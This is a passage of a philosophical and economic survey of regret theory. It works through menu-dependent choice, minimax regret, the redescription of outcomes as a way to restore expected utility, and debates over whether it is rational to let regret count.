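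Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, show what a choice function can record that a ranking cannot. Ida is playing a game against Joe, who moves left or right. Her four actions, which we can call Up, Middle, Centre and Down, pay her as follows:

| Action | Joe moves left | Joe moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 |
| Middle | 3 | 0 |
| Centre | 1 | 3 |
| Down | 1 | 2 |

Ida is sure only that Joe will move right with a probability of at least 0.25. She calculates each action's expected regret under every probability from 0.25 to 1 and judges the action by the highest figure. This is 3 for Up, Middle and Centre, and 3.25 for Down, so she would accept Up, Middle or Centre. If Up becomes unavailable, the best payoff when Joe moves left drops from 5 to 3. Middle's highest expected regret is still 3, but Centre's falls to 1.5 and Down's to 1.75, so she would now accept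 only Centre. No single ranking fits both choices, because the first requires Middle and Centre to be level and the second requires Centre to be above Middle.

Galeazzi and Marti need choice functions because players in a game also have to think about how other players choose. If Joe suspects that Ida minimises regret, a model that gives her one fixed preference ordering cannot represent that suspicion.

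### When regret leaves choice alone

The axiom systems for regret are easier to compare once we know when regret makes no difference to choice at all. Suppose that the agent has a single probability for each state and that her regret is always K times her shortfall from the best available outcome. Write m(s) for the utility of the best outcome in state s. The expected regret of act f is then

K × (Σ P(s) × m(s) − U(f)).

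The sum depends on which acts are on the menu, but it is the same for each of them. The act with the highest expected utility therefore also has the lowest expected regret, so the agent chooses as she would if she felt no regret.

So in theories that measure regret from the best available outcome, menu-dependent choice requires either that regret grow out of proportion to the shortfall or that the agent lack a single probability for each state. Ida is an example of the second case. To illustrate the first, suppose the two states in the a, b, c table are equally probable and regret is the square of the shortfall. In the menu {a, b}, the expected regrets are 32 for a and 18 for b. When c is added, they are 44.5 for a, 60.5 for b and 84.5 for c. An agent who minimises expected regret therefore switches from b to a, as she would under minimax regret, even though she has a single probability for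 each state. An expected utility maximiser would choose b from both menus.

### Axioms for larger menus

Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, replaced their first treatment of choice among three or more options with a more general one. The new treatment still allows pairwise preferences to cycle. They set out to show that an agent with such preferences will not go round the cycle forever, and that nobody can use the cycle to pump money out of her until she is bankrupt.

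They compared their approach with Fishburn's, which uses chance as a different way to escape cycles. Suppose our agent lets a random device pick A1 with probability 0.39, A2 with probability 0.42 and A3 with probability 0.19. The weighted sum that compares this mixture with any one of the three acts is zero, apart from rounding, so she prefers none of the acts to the mixture. But if the device picks A1, she has to abide by the draw even though she would choose A3 over A1 in a straight choice.

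Adding the sure 5.9 changed her choice from A2 to A3, which shows why one might want a more restrictive theory. Quiggin (1994), in *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, found that a simple non-manipulability requirement determines the form of regret theory for menus of any size. The requirement is that adding an act that does worse than some available act in every state must not affect the choice. *Recognising the irrelevance of statewise–dominated alternatives* applies the same principle to a road pricing experiment, to decide which of the options offered to people should count as part of their choice set.

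In Quiggin's form, the value of an act in a state depends only on what the agent gets and the best outcome she could have had there. An act that does worse than another in every state never supplies the best outcome, so adding it has no effect on her choice. We can apply this to the cycle without changing any pairwise choice by dropping rejoicing and setting regret equal to the square of the shortfall from the best outcome. The best outcomes in the three states are 6, 10 and 15. A2 then scores −18.4, A3 scores −28.4 and A1 scores −29.6. She chooses A2, and still chooses it when the sure 5.9 is added.

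This makes her harder to manipulate, but her choices still depend on the menu. An act that is best in just one state can change what she chooses, as c did. Her choices can also still violate stochastic dominance. Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, had already shown that regret theory requires such violations. The theory does satisfy a dominance rule that is weaker than stochastic dominance but stronger than the rule that an act which is better in every state must be preferred.

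Savage's rule also has the weakness of ignoring how likely the states are. It gives a shortfall of 11 the same weight whether the state almost never occurs or nearly always does. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives axioms for an agent who is averse to regret and also makes judgements of likelihood. One special case of his model is minimax regret with a set of probabilities, the rule that Ida follows. Savage's rule is the extreme version, in which the set contains every possible probability. Another special case is a smooth model of regret aversion. The model has to give up contraction consistency. Hayashi's work on choice over time keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for lotteries with known probabilities, so an agent of that kind can follow the standard theory fully in a casino even if her choice of career depends on the menu.

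An agent who uses a set of probabilities has to revise it when she learns something. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, note that an agent who updates each probability separately cannot always learn properly, because a probability that the evidence has made very implausible may stay in the set and continue to determine the worst case. They propose giving each probability a weight and multiplying the expected regret under that probability by its weight, so that implausible probabilities gradually lose their influence.

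By accepting the menu dependence of minimax regret, an agent keeps a form of independence that other cautious rules violate. One such rule is maximin, which picks the act with the best worst-case outcome. Both rules select b from the earlier acts a = (0, 10) and b = (8, 4). Now a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the act she chose or a fixed act worth (20, 0). The expected utilities in the two states become (10, 5) if she chose a and (14, 2) if she chose b. Under maximin she switches to a, because 5 is more than 2, although the fixed act is the same whichever she picks. Under minimax regret she stays with b, because the coin halves every regret, reducing the maximum from 8 to 4 for a and from 6 to 3 for b. Maximin therefore violates independence, although its ranking of acts does not depend on the menu. An expected utility maximiser satisfies independence and has a ranking that does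 not depend on the menu, but she must be able to assign a probability to every state.

Statisticians may know how probable each observation would be if a given model of the world were true, but they often have no probability for the model itself. Stoye (2011) provides a common set of axioms for the decision criteria they use in this situation and compares these criteria with Bayesianism.

The companion paper *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) does the same for several versions of minimax regret. (A choice correspondence is a choice function that may select more than one act.) The paper's main idea is to use menu dependence to detect ambiguity, which is the lack of a single probability. With one probability, considering expected regret doesn't change the choice, so if an agent of this type reverses her preference between two acts when a third is added, we can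 infer that she was unsure of the probabilities. This inference depends on the assumption about her type. The agent who chose B1 from the full menu gave each state a probability of one third, and reversed her preference because her regret was not proportional. An observer who saw only the reversal could not tell her from someone like Ida.

Stoye also connects these choice functions with rankings. As the a, b, c example illustrates, an act has the same regrets, and so the same score, in any two menus with the same best outcome in each state. Choices from menus that share these best outcomes therefore follow one ranking, which changes only when the best outcomes do. Results about ordinary preferences can then carry over to agents who minimise regret.

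### Preferring a shorter menu

An agent may feel strong regret without ever showing it in what she picks from a menu. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, looks for it in her choice of menus. In his example, someone books a restaurant before she knows what she will feel like eating. With equal probability, beef will be worth 4 to her and chicken 1, or beef will be worth 2 and chicken 4. On average, beef is worth 3 and chicken 2.5. One restaurant serves only beef, another only chicken, and a third both.

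At the third restaurant she orders beef because it is better on average. But half the time chicken would have been better by 2, and she will wish she had ordered it. If her regret is K times the shortfall, her expected regret is K, so the restaurant is worth 3 − K to her. She therefore prefers the restaurant that serves only beef, where she gets the same dish without the regret. If K is more than 0.5, she even prefers the restaurant that serves only chicken to the one that serves both. She orders beef at the third restaurant however large K is, because her regret is proportional to the shortfall and she assigns a single probability to each possibility.

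Sarver characterises such an agent with four axioms, which are conservative for a theory of regret. Her preferences over menus are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity and a version of independence. Under the fourth axiom, which he calls dominance, adding an act q to a menu never makes the menu better for her if it already contains an act p that she finds at least as good when she considers each on its own. In the standard theory, adding q would make no difference, because a menu is worth as much as its best member. Sarver gives up that equality and allows q to make the menu worse. He proves that preferences over menus fit his regret formula if and only if they satisfy all four axioms.

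Temptation could also lead someone to avoid a longer menu. A dieter may prefer a restaurant without desserts because she expects to order one against her own better judgement. Sarver's agent doesn't have this worry, because she will order the dish she would have committed to in advance. A harder objection is that booking the beef restaurant only moves the regret to an earlier decision, since she could have booked somewhere that served chicken. Sarver replies that his model describes the regret that choosing within a menu adds to any regret about choosing the menu, and that it is consistent with a more general model containing both. The reply seems to require the psychological assumption, though a plausible one for many people, that turning down a restaurant hurts less than turning down a dish on the menu in front of her.

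Buturak and Evren (2017) use a similar asymmetry to explain choice overload, in which people who face many options choose a default. On their account, anticipated regret biases people towards the default. Suppose that the diner can also stay at home, which is worth 2.4 to her and brings no regret, and that K is 1. She goes out if the restaurant serves only beef, which is worth 3. If it adds chicken, eating there is worth only 2, and she stays at home.

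## Whether redescribing outcomes restores expected utility

The diner who goes out for beef but stays home once the restaurant adds chicken seems to rank beef both above and below an evening at home. She could answer that the two menus offered her different things. Beef with nothing else to order is worth 3 to her, an evening at home is worth 2.4, and beef after turning down chicken is worth 2. A single ranking of these three items explains both her choices.

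Loomes and Sugden defended regret theory in much the same way in 1982. On their reading, someone who prefers A to B ranks "choosing A and rejecting B" above "choosing B and rejecting A". Bell treated regret as a second attribute of the outcome, alongside money.

A coarse outcome describes only what the agent gets, while a fine outcome also describes what she rejected to get it. Replacing coarse outcomes with fine ones makes regret-sensitive choices fit the expected utility formula. Critics object that almost any choices would fit the formula if outcomes could be redescribed this way, and that the theory's own foundations rule out such outcomes.

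### The cycle in fine outcomes

Let "6 not 15" stand for the fine outcome of getting 6 and having missed 15. Its utility is the modified utility from regret theory, which for the agent with the three-act cycle is 6 − 40.5 = −34.5. She can choose one of the three acts and reject another in six ways:

| Combination | State 1 (0.4) | State 2 (0.2) | State 3 (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
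| A3, rejecting A1 | 0 not 6: −18 | 0 not 6: −18 | 15 not 6: 55.5 | 11.4 |
| A2, rejecting A3 | 0 not 0: 0 | 10 not 0: 60 | 10 not 15: −2.5 | 11.0 |
| A1, rejecting A2 | 6 not 0: 24 | 6 not 10: −2 | 6 not 10: −2 | 8.4 |
| A2, rejecting A1 | 0 not 6: −18 | 10 not 6: 18 | 10 not 6: 18 | 3.6 |
| A3, rejecting A2 | 0 not 0: 0 | 0 not 10: −50 | 15 not 10: 27.5 | 1.0 |
| A1, rejecting A3 | 6 not 0: 24 | 6 not 0: 24 | 6 not 15: −34.5 | 0.6 |

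She chooses A1 over A2 because 8.4 is more than 3.6, A2 over A3 because 11.0 is more than 1.0, and A3 over A1 because 11.4 is more than 0.6. In each case she maximises expected utility, and the six combinations have a single, transitive ranking.

The cycle disappears because no combination appears in more than one of her choices. Transitivity can fail only if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so two of her choices must share an item. Under the coarse description, they share A2, since she prefers A1 to A2 and A2 to A3. Under the fine description, the first choice involves A2-rejecting-A1 and the second involves A2-rejecting-A3, so the two choices have no item in common.

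Contraction consistency still holds for the same reason. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who thinks it rude to take the biggest slice of cake on the plate. She takes the middle one of three slices, but takes the small one when the largest is missing. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, consider describing each slice together with what it leaves for the other guest. "The small slice for me and the middle one for you" is then on the two-slice menu but not on the three-slice menu, where the other guest could also have the largest. The two-slice menu is no longer part of the three-slice menu, so the condition does not apply to the pair and holds vacuously.

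Baccelli and Mongin take the same view of redescribing the slices by rank, but that seems too harsh. Under this description, the short menu has the largest and second-largest slices, and the long menu adds only the smallest. The guest takes the second-largest from both, so contraction consistency applies and her choices satisfy it. We can also predict that she will take the second-largest of five slices.

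### Axioms that forbid nothing

Imagine an agent who takes the alphabetically first act when the menu has an even number of acts, and the alphabetically last when the number is odd. No ranking of the acts fits her choices. But suppose that the description of an outcome can include the menu and the act that led to it. We can then give a utility of 1 to every outcome of the act she takes from a given menu, and 0 to every outcome of the other acts on that menu. The act she takes always has an expected utility of 1 and the others 0, so she maximises expected utility.

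This recipe works for any pattern of choice. It also works for any probabilities, since a weighted average of ones is always one. So if any difference of context may enter the outcome, the axioms rule out no pattern of choice. We can't use them to show that an agent has made a mistake, and none of her choices could count as evidence against them.

The fine outcomes in the cycle mention much less. They record what she got and what the other act would have paid in the same state. If she maximises expected utility over outcomes of this kind, she prefers f to g when

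Σ P(s) × [u(f(s) not g(s)) − u(g(s) not f(s))] > 0, summed over all states s.

The bracket is zero in any state where f and g pay the same, whatever u is. So she cannot choose the safe option in the first of Allais's two choices on numbered tickets and the risky one in the second. If she is offered the same prize on either of two events, she will also bet on the one she thinks more likely, as long as she would rather win the prize than miss it. Her choices therefore still reveal something about her probabilities.

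A description can therefore be fine enough to remove the cycle without depriving the theory of content, but this one does not explain the Allais pattern. Baccelli and Mongin develop the redescription of Allais's choices using existing theories of regret and disappointment. They find that the resulting theory either preserves the axiom those choices seem to violate or reproduces the choices, but never does both. In the earlier ticket calculations, for example, the regretful agent switched only when the options were separate lotteries, and then she violated independence.

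A theorist could restore expected utility by adding more to the description of an outcome, such as whether the rejected option was a guaranteed win. She then needs a reason to include guarantees but exclude details such as the options' alphabetical order. Broome proposes distinguishing outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that such principles are enough, because a redescription can satisfy them and still be trivial or underdeveloped. They prefer to develop each redescription with the ordinary tools of decision theory and see what follows.

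### Outcomes that Savage's theory cannot use

Savage explained a consequence, his word for an outcome, as anything that may happen to the person choosing. Missing 15 seems to fit this informal explanation, but Sugden argues in *Rational Choice* that it doesn't count as a consequence, because Savage's theorem requires more of consequences than the explanation suggests.

Savage's theorem starts from a set of outcomes and counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. The agent must also have a preference between any two of these acts. Savage wanted preferences to be observable in choices, at least in principle, so he took a preference for f over g to mean that the agent would choose f if f and g were the only acts available. Each pair of acts must therefore be a choice that somebody could face.

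Savage's proof depends on this freedom. In the proof, the theorist measures an outcome's utility by comparing an act that gives the outcome in every state with an act that gives something better if an event E occurs and something worse otherwise. The lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam measured Bangkok's utility in much the same way.

Measuring "6 not 15" in this way would require a choice between an act that gives "6 not 15" in every state and an act that gives "10 not 0" if E occurs and "0 not 10" if it doesn't. Nobody can offer this choice. If the alternatives are a sure 6 and a gamble on 10 or 0, an agent who takes the 6 has missed either 10 or 0, not 15. An agent who takes the gamble has missed 6, not 10 or 0. Adding a third act that always pays 15 would not help, because an agent who took the gamble would then have missed 15 as well.

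Sugden concludes that the description of a consequence cannot refer to the event in which it occurs, the act that produced it, or the other acts on the menu. He adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has its own version of the rectangular field assumption, so the same restriction applies there.

Transitivity is attractive as a requirement of rationality only if the outcomes include everything that matters to the agent. Coarse outcomes leave out something that matters to her, so we have no good reason to expect her preferences over them to be transitive. Fine outcomes include it, but they are not consequences in Savage's sense. Sugden therefore holds that transitivity cannot be defended as a necessary property of rationality within Savage's theory, and that a similar argument applies to the sure-thing principle.

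The objection shows that Savage's theorem does not guarantee the utilities of fine outcomes. The calculations in the cycle table are unaffected, because they take those utilities from a formula that regret theory assumes. But her choices between acts are not enough to determine the utilities. Suppose that she feels no regret and rejoices twice as much, so that R(d) is d² when d is positive and 0 otherwise. Her Q function stays the same, and so does every choice between two acts. But A1-rejecting-A3 now has an expected utility of 27.6 and A2-rejecting-A3 has one of 26, where the earlier figures were 0.6 and 11.0. Their order has reversed, and she can never reveal which order is right by choosing between them, because no menu offers both.

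Broome replies, as Sugden reports, that a preference that bears on no possible choice can still be a judgement about which of two things is better, reached by thinking about what is good. Our agent may judge that taking A1 and rejecting A3 would be worse than taking A2 and rejecting A3, just as a person can judge that one childhood would have been happier than another. This makes sense of the missing preferences, but it means giving up Savage's requirement that choices reveal them. Evidence of these preferences would have to come from what the agent says, or from choices between whole menus, like those of Sarver's diner, who picks a restaurant before she picks a dish.

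If an outcome names the whole act she rejected, the rectangular field assumption requires even stranger fine acts, such as one that gives "6, having rejected A2" in state 1 and "6, having rejected A3" in state 2. In a choice between two acts she rejects only one, so she could not perform this act and then judge it.

### Desires about what might have been

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that does not need such acts. It ranks propositions, such as "she takes A1" or "she takes A1 and misses 15". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probability if it is true:

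Des(A) = Σ Prob(w | A) × Des(w), summed over all worlds w.

An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. There is no possible world in which she misses out on 15 without having been offered it, so the theory does not require her to judge how good that would be.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker gave the axioms for this theory, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity, averaging and impartiality. Under averaging, "X or Y" ranks between X and Y if the two cannot both be true. Impartiality provides a test of equal probability. If X and Y are equally desirable and equally probable, then "X or Z" and "Y or Z" are equally desirable for any Z incompatible with both.

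Suppose our agent must accept or refuse A1 before she learns whether the alternative is A2 or A3, and she assigns probability p to A2. Accepting is worth 8.4p + 0.6(1 − p) to her, and refusing is worth 3.6p + 11.4(1 − p), so she accepts if p is more than about 0.69. The desirability of accepting A1 changes with what she believes she would be turning down, even though the desirability of each world stays fixed.

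As theorists usually apply it, Jeffrey's theory still leaves regret out, because its propositions describe only what happens. Jeffrey tried to add propositions about what would have happened, but came to expect that the problem was unsolvable. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) adds them by replacing each world with a list of worlds. The first is the actual world, and the others are the worlds that would be actual under various suppositions. In one such list, our agent takes A1 and gets 6 in the actual world, and gets 15 in the world that would have been actual if she had taken A3. Her probabilities and utilities apply to whole lists, so she can value the 6 less because she missed the 15. Sets of lists combine logically in the same way as sets of worlds, so Bolker's theorem applies to them without change.

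Unlike regret theory, this framework can handle the Allais choices on numbered tickets. A person who took the risky option and drew ticket 1 has missed $2,400 in both choices, so the payoffs on that ticket don't distinguish the two cases. But the other option would have guaranteed her a win only in the first choice. Bradley and Stefánsson take people with Allais's preferences to mind losing that guarantee.

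Redescribing outcomes can also account for preferences that don't involve regret. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than choose either patient outright. If all that matters is who gets the kidney, tossing the coin is worth the average of the two outcomes, which can't be higher than both. The preference makes sense if "Bob gets it, and Ann would have got it on tails" is better than "Bob gets it, and would have got it anyway". Broome's approach adds regret to the outcomes in one case and fairness in the other. Bradley and Stefánsson instead treat both as examples of caring about what might have been, though they leave it to moral philosophy and psychology to explain why people care.

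They do not call such an agent an expected utility maximiser, because they reserve that name for agents who satisfy two further conditions. They prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient, given Jeffrey's other assumptions. One is ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. The other is separability, which requires that the desirability of what would happen in one event not depend on what would happen in another. They think reason requires neither, and point out that separability even restricts beliefs. Suppose exactly one of two boxes contains a prize. Someone who learns that she would win by opening the left box should infer that she would lose by opening the right one. Separability rules out this inference, because it implies that the two facts are probabilistically independent.

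The disagreement with Bell is partly about what "expected utility" means. The regretful agent maximizes expected utility if any probability-weighted average of utilities counts, but not if the utilities must depend only on what actually happens.

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the triviality objection does not return, because they add the new propositions by a general rule and require an agent's preferences among all propositions to satisfy Bolker's axioms. This requirement restricts her preferences as a whole but hardly restricts her choices, because a possible world specifies both the menu and what she chose from it, and the axioms don't limit how desirable she finds that world. The agent who chooses by alphabetical order can therefore satisfy the axioms too, if she finds worlds in which she follows that order more desirable than worlds in which she doesn't.

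Statisticians have taken up a similar idea, counterfactual utility, which may depend on all of a patient's potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to her under each available treatment. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives axioms for such utilities and the extra axiom that reduces them to standard ones. It also gives a foundation for additive counterfactual utilities, which add up a separate term for each potential outcome. These additive utilities meet the condition under which data can identify their expected value.

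Regret that changes an agent's choices cannot be split into a separate term for each outcome. The formula C(x) + R(C(x) − C(y)) splits this way only if R is linear, and linear regret leaves choices unchanged. For any other R, the average across patients depends on which pairs of outcomes the two treatments would produce in the same patient. A trial normally cannot reveal these pairs, because each patient receives only one of the treatments.

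### How finely to divide outcomes

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, presents the choice of how to describe outcomes as a dilemma. If theorists divide outcomes as finely as possible and put no other limits on utilities, an agent's preferences will fit any number of utility functions and any probability function. If they divide outcomes more coarsely or limit the utilities, there may be no consistent utilities. Buchak focuses on risk. Her character Rhoda gives extra weight to what happens in the worse states, and Buchak argues that redescribing Rhoda's outcomes cannot make her an expected utility maximiser.

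The philosopher Richard Pettigrew found a redescription that avoids both problems. He pairs each outcome with the act that produced it, and chooses the utilities of the pairs so that the expected utility of an act equals Rhoda's own valuation of it. Buchak accepts that the method is consistent but doubts that its numbers mean anything. For example, if an act's outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 for Rhoda, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Pettigrew's method gives the pairs utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the outcome she values most gets the lowest utility.

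Since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, we may subtract 3 from Rhoda's original utilities, which gives the pairs 0, 2.2 and 1.2. Subtracting 5 instead gives them −3.4, 0 and 0.4. All three sets of numbers represent the same preferences between acts, but each ranks the fine outcomes in a different order. So if there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks the fine outcomes, we cannot infer it from Pettigrew's utilities.

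Fine-grained outcomes that include regret pass this test. Modified utility adds a function of the difference between choiceless utilities to C(x), so subtracting 3 from every choiceless utility subtracts 3 from every modified utility and keeps their order. These outcomes have a related weakness, since their order depends on the split between regret and rejoicing, which pairwise choices do not reveal. But regret and rejoicing are feelings that a person could report, while Pettigrew's numbers mix Rhoda's attitude to risk with her attitude to the outcomes.

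Wolfgang Schwarz questions the assumption that coarse outcomes are the default and finer ones need special justification. In *Localism in decision theory*, he argues that Allais's choices are a counterexample only to localist decision theory, in which utility depends solely on local features of an outcome. He writes that real people care about more than these features and are not irrational for doing so. He counts Buchak among the few theorists who have defended localism, on the ground that the alternative puts too few constraints on rational choice.

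Schwarz is inclined to keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. He reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, consider it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and he allows that they may be right. Their view seems too pessimistic for choices between two acts. Loomes and Sugden's agent already maximises the expected value of a constrained utility function, C(x) + R(C(x) − C(y)), and the cycle table took only a few lines of arithmetic.

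### Predicting from one menu to another

Someone who watches an agent choose A1 over A2 and A2 over A3 would normally predict that she will choose A1 over A3. This prediction follows from transitivity when outcomes are coarse, but not when they are fine, because the two observed choices then involve four of the six combinations and the next choice is between the other two.

The problem grows quickly with the number of acts. An observer who gives each of ten acts a single utility needs only ten numbers to cover every menu. Those acts can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and an observer who gives each act a separate utility in each menu that contains it needs 5,110 numbers. If those numbers can take any values, a choice from one menu provides no information about choices from the other 1,012.

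Redescription does preserve much of expected utility theory. The agent has a consistent ranking of everything she might get, regret included, and within any one menu the expected utility formula picks out her best act. If she can say how much she would mind missing out in each case, she can use the formula to work out whether the extra money is worth the risk of regret.

To predict her choices from a new menu, an observer needs to know how she arrives at the utilities of fine outcomes. Someone who knows C and R can fill in all six rows of the cycle table before she makes any choice. An observer who has seen only her choices from pairs can estimate Q and predict her choices from other pairs, including cycles, but can't predict her choices from larger menus, as we saw.

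These are assumptions about the psychology of regret, and any of them could be false. Expected utility theory does not supply them. The prediction that our agent will choose A3 over A1 comes from the convexity of her Q function. Without that assumption, an economist who kept the fine outcomes and the expected utility formula could not predict which she would choose.

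## Whether it is rational to let regret count

In 1982, Loomes and Sugden answered the charge that it is irrational to let regret count. They argued that a choice can be rational or irrational, but regret is an experience, which a person either has or doesn't have. If she knows that she will feel it, she has no reason to choose as though she won't. Sugden later put the point in Hume's terms, describing regret as one more passion for reason to serve.

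Someone who lets regret count can still be wrong about how much regret she will feel. If she expects a lost bet to spoil her month but would forget it by the evening, her choice rests on a false belief, which Hume allowed reason to correct. The defence of letting regret count therefore applies only to people who predict their regret accurately.

### Regret over a fair draw

Regret can be useful. A driver who regrets not checking his tyres will probably check them next time. But Bleichrodt and Wakker (2015), in *Regret Theory: A Bold Alternative to the Alternatives*, object that nobody can learn anything from a fair draw. Someone who chose sensibly and drew the wrong ticket should choose the same way again, so her regret only hurts her, which they call self-inflicted harm.

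A defender of letting regret count can agree that she would be better off without regret, and still deny that she should choose as if she didn't feel it. A man who is terrified of flying may know that his fear is out of proportion. He has a good reason to get treatment, but if he has to travel tomorrow, he also has a good reason to take the train.

It is also not obvious that regret harms her overall. In the earlier three-act cycle, the agent chooses A3 over A1. Each act has an expected choiceless utility of 6, but once we count her feelings, A3 is worth 11.4 to her, because on average she expects more rejoicing than regret. A pill that removed both feelings would make her worse off by 5.4.

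Suppose instead that she never rejoices, and her regret is the square of the shortfall. Her Q function is the same, so she makes the same pairwise choices, but A3 is now worth −15.6 to her and A1 is worth −26.4. She should take the pill, which would raise her from −15.6 to 6. If there is no pill, she should still choose A3, since ignoring her regret and taking A1 would leave her 10.8 worse off. We therefore can't tell from her pairwise choices whether her regret harms her on balance.

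Bleichrodt and Wakker's argument therefore works better as advice about which feelings to cultivate than about what to choose. The two may be hard to separate over a lifetime, since someone who always acts on a feeling may never lose it.

### Regret and self-blame

The defence treats regret as a bare feeling, but Sugden himself soon suggested, in *Regret, recrimination and rationality* (1985), that its intensity may depend on how far a person blames herself for the decision, as well as on the gap between what she has and what she might have had. He thought that leaving out self-blame was a useful simplification for many problems but a serious obstacle to developing the theory. Landman's example, quoted in *The role of emotions in consumption choices*, distinguishes regret from disappointment: a child is disappointed that the Tooth Fairy forgot his tooth, while his parents regret the lapse.

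The original formula has no place for this, because R depends only on a difference in utility. Vravosinos (2025), in *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games*, adds a term for blaming someone else. Suppose two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Hunting a hare always pays 0. Hunting a stag pays 1 if both players do it, and −1 to a player who does it alone. If Ann hunts the stag and Ben doesn't, she would have done better by 1 to hunt a hare. But Ben would also have done better to join her, and then she would have had 1. In the model, her regret is

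α × max{0 − [β × 1 + (1 − β) × (−1)], 0},

where α is the intensity of her regret and β, between 0 and 1, is her tendency to blame others. Her regret is α if β is 0, half of that if β is 0.25, and nothing if β is 0.5 or more, although her shortfall is 1 in every case.

Vravosinos uses this to explain an experiment in which people were more willing to hunt the stag with another person than with a computer that chose at random, even when the chance of cooperation was the same. They could blame a person who let them down, but not a computer. If he is right, people have the least chance to shift the blame in a fair draw, even though, according to Bleichrodt and Wakker, they also have the least reason to blame themselves there.

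Self-blame is harder to defend on Hume's view than a simple wish that things had gone better. To blame herself, a person normally has to think she ought to have chosen differently. After a fair draw and a sensible choice, that thought is false, so Hume can call the passion, or at least the judgement behind it, unreasonable. The simple wish doesn't depend on that thought, because someone can wish she had picked the other ticket while knowing she had no reason to pick it. Even if self-blame is unreasonable, a person who correctly expects to feel it is in the same position as the man who is afraid of flying.

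### Whether choices can contradict each other

A critic could set aside the feeling of regret and object that cyclic choices are inconsistent, whatever their cause. Savage compared his axioms with the principles of logic and wanted to use them to check his own decisions. Sugden challenged this use of consistency in a second 1985 paper, *Why be consistent?*, and returned to it in his 1991 survey.

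The survey's main example concerns completeness. Jane can have £10 for certain, or £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. She badly wants the £15,000, but her chance of getting it is only 1 in 1,024, and she can't see how to weigh a strong desire she has a tiny chance of satisfying against a weak one she can certainly satisfy. If we raise the sure amount to £10.01, she still can't decide. If her indecision were indifference, transitivity would require her to be indifferent between £10 and £10.01, but she would certainly take the £10.01.

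Jane violates Savage's axioms however we describe her, because they require her either to prefer one option or to be indifferent. Yet she has no false beliefs and has made no error in her reasoning. Sugden concludes that her desires don't contain enough information to settle the choice. Whether a person's desires have the structure that Savage's theory requires depends on her psychology, and reason can't supply that structure if it is missing.

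He also tries to work out what could make two choices inconsistent. He tentatively suggests that a rational person who makes a choice commits herself to a set of reasons that determine it. Two choices are then inconsistent if no single set of reasons could determine both. This explains how Savage could find fault with a pattern of choices without knowing anything about the chooser's desires.

The regretful agent passes this test. She takes A1 over A2, A2 over A3 and A3 over A1 for the same reason each time: she expects the chosen act to leave her better off, counting her feelings about the rejected one. But the agent who follows alphabetical order also passes if "the number of options is even" can count as a reason, so the requirement rules out nothing unless we limit what can be a reason.

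### Broome's test

Broome holds that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If it isn't, rationality requires us to be indifferent between them, and we have to describe them the same way before we apply the axioms.

He applied the idea to the man whose preferences over home, Rome and mountaineering seem cyclic, and who thinks it cowardly to stay at home only when the alternative is mountaineering. If cowardice is a reason to think worse of staying at home, then staying at home counts as two different options, depending on the alternative, and his preferences are not cyclic. If it isn't, staying at home is a single option and his preferences violate transitivity. His choices can't show us which is true, so we have to decide whether he has a good reason to care about the difference.

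The alphabetical chooser fails the same test, at least if the order of the names makes no difference to how her life goes. It is not rational to prefer a prize from a menu of four to the same prize from a menu of five, so she is not entitled to count the prize as two different outcomes. Once it counts as one outcome, her choices violate the axioms.

For regret, the result depends on what the agent cares about. If missing 15 will make her miserable, "6 not 15" includes more misery than "6 not 10". It is rational to prefer less misery, so the outcomes differ and her cycle disappears. This holds even if the misery is unreasonable, because she still suffers it. But suppose she expects to feel nothing and just thinks it worse to have 6 when she might have had 15. Then whether her preferences are rational depends on whether the bare fact of having missed something can be a reason. Bradley and Stefánsson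 think such desires are rationally permissible, while Bleichrodt and Wakker's argument suggests that a missed prize in a fair draw should not matter to her.

If breaking her rule would distress the alphabetical chooser, it is rational for her to prefer avoiding that distress, so she passes the test. We could close this loophole by counting only justified feelings, but then, oddly, someone whose distress would be real but unjustified must choose as though she won't feel it.

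Under Broome's test, we need to know which preferences between outcomes are rational before we can tell whether someone has violated transitivity. This is awkward for anyone who shares Hume's view that reason cannot condemn a preference between outcomes but still wants to require transitivity. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argued that this middle position is unstable. Unless reason requires indifference between some outcomes, the Humean can always divide outcomes finely enough to remove a violation, so transitivity requires nothing.

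Broome and Sugden both think that Hume's conception of reason can't support transitivity as a substantive requirement. Broome therefore wants a richer conception of reason, while Sugden keeps Hume's and drops the requirement. Regret is easier to defend on Sugden's view. On Broome's view, the defence needs an argument that regret is worth avoiding, though that argument is short if the person will really feel regret.

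### The last apple and the invitation to tea

Sen argued in *Internal consistency of choice* (1993) that choices can't contradict each other in the way that statements can, because choosing something doesn't assert anything. If a person chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, we can't say whether anything is wrong until we know what she was trying to do.

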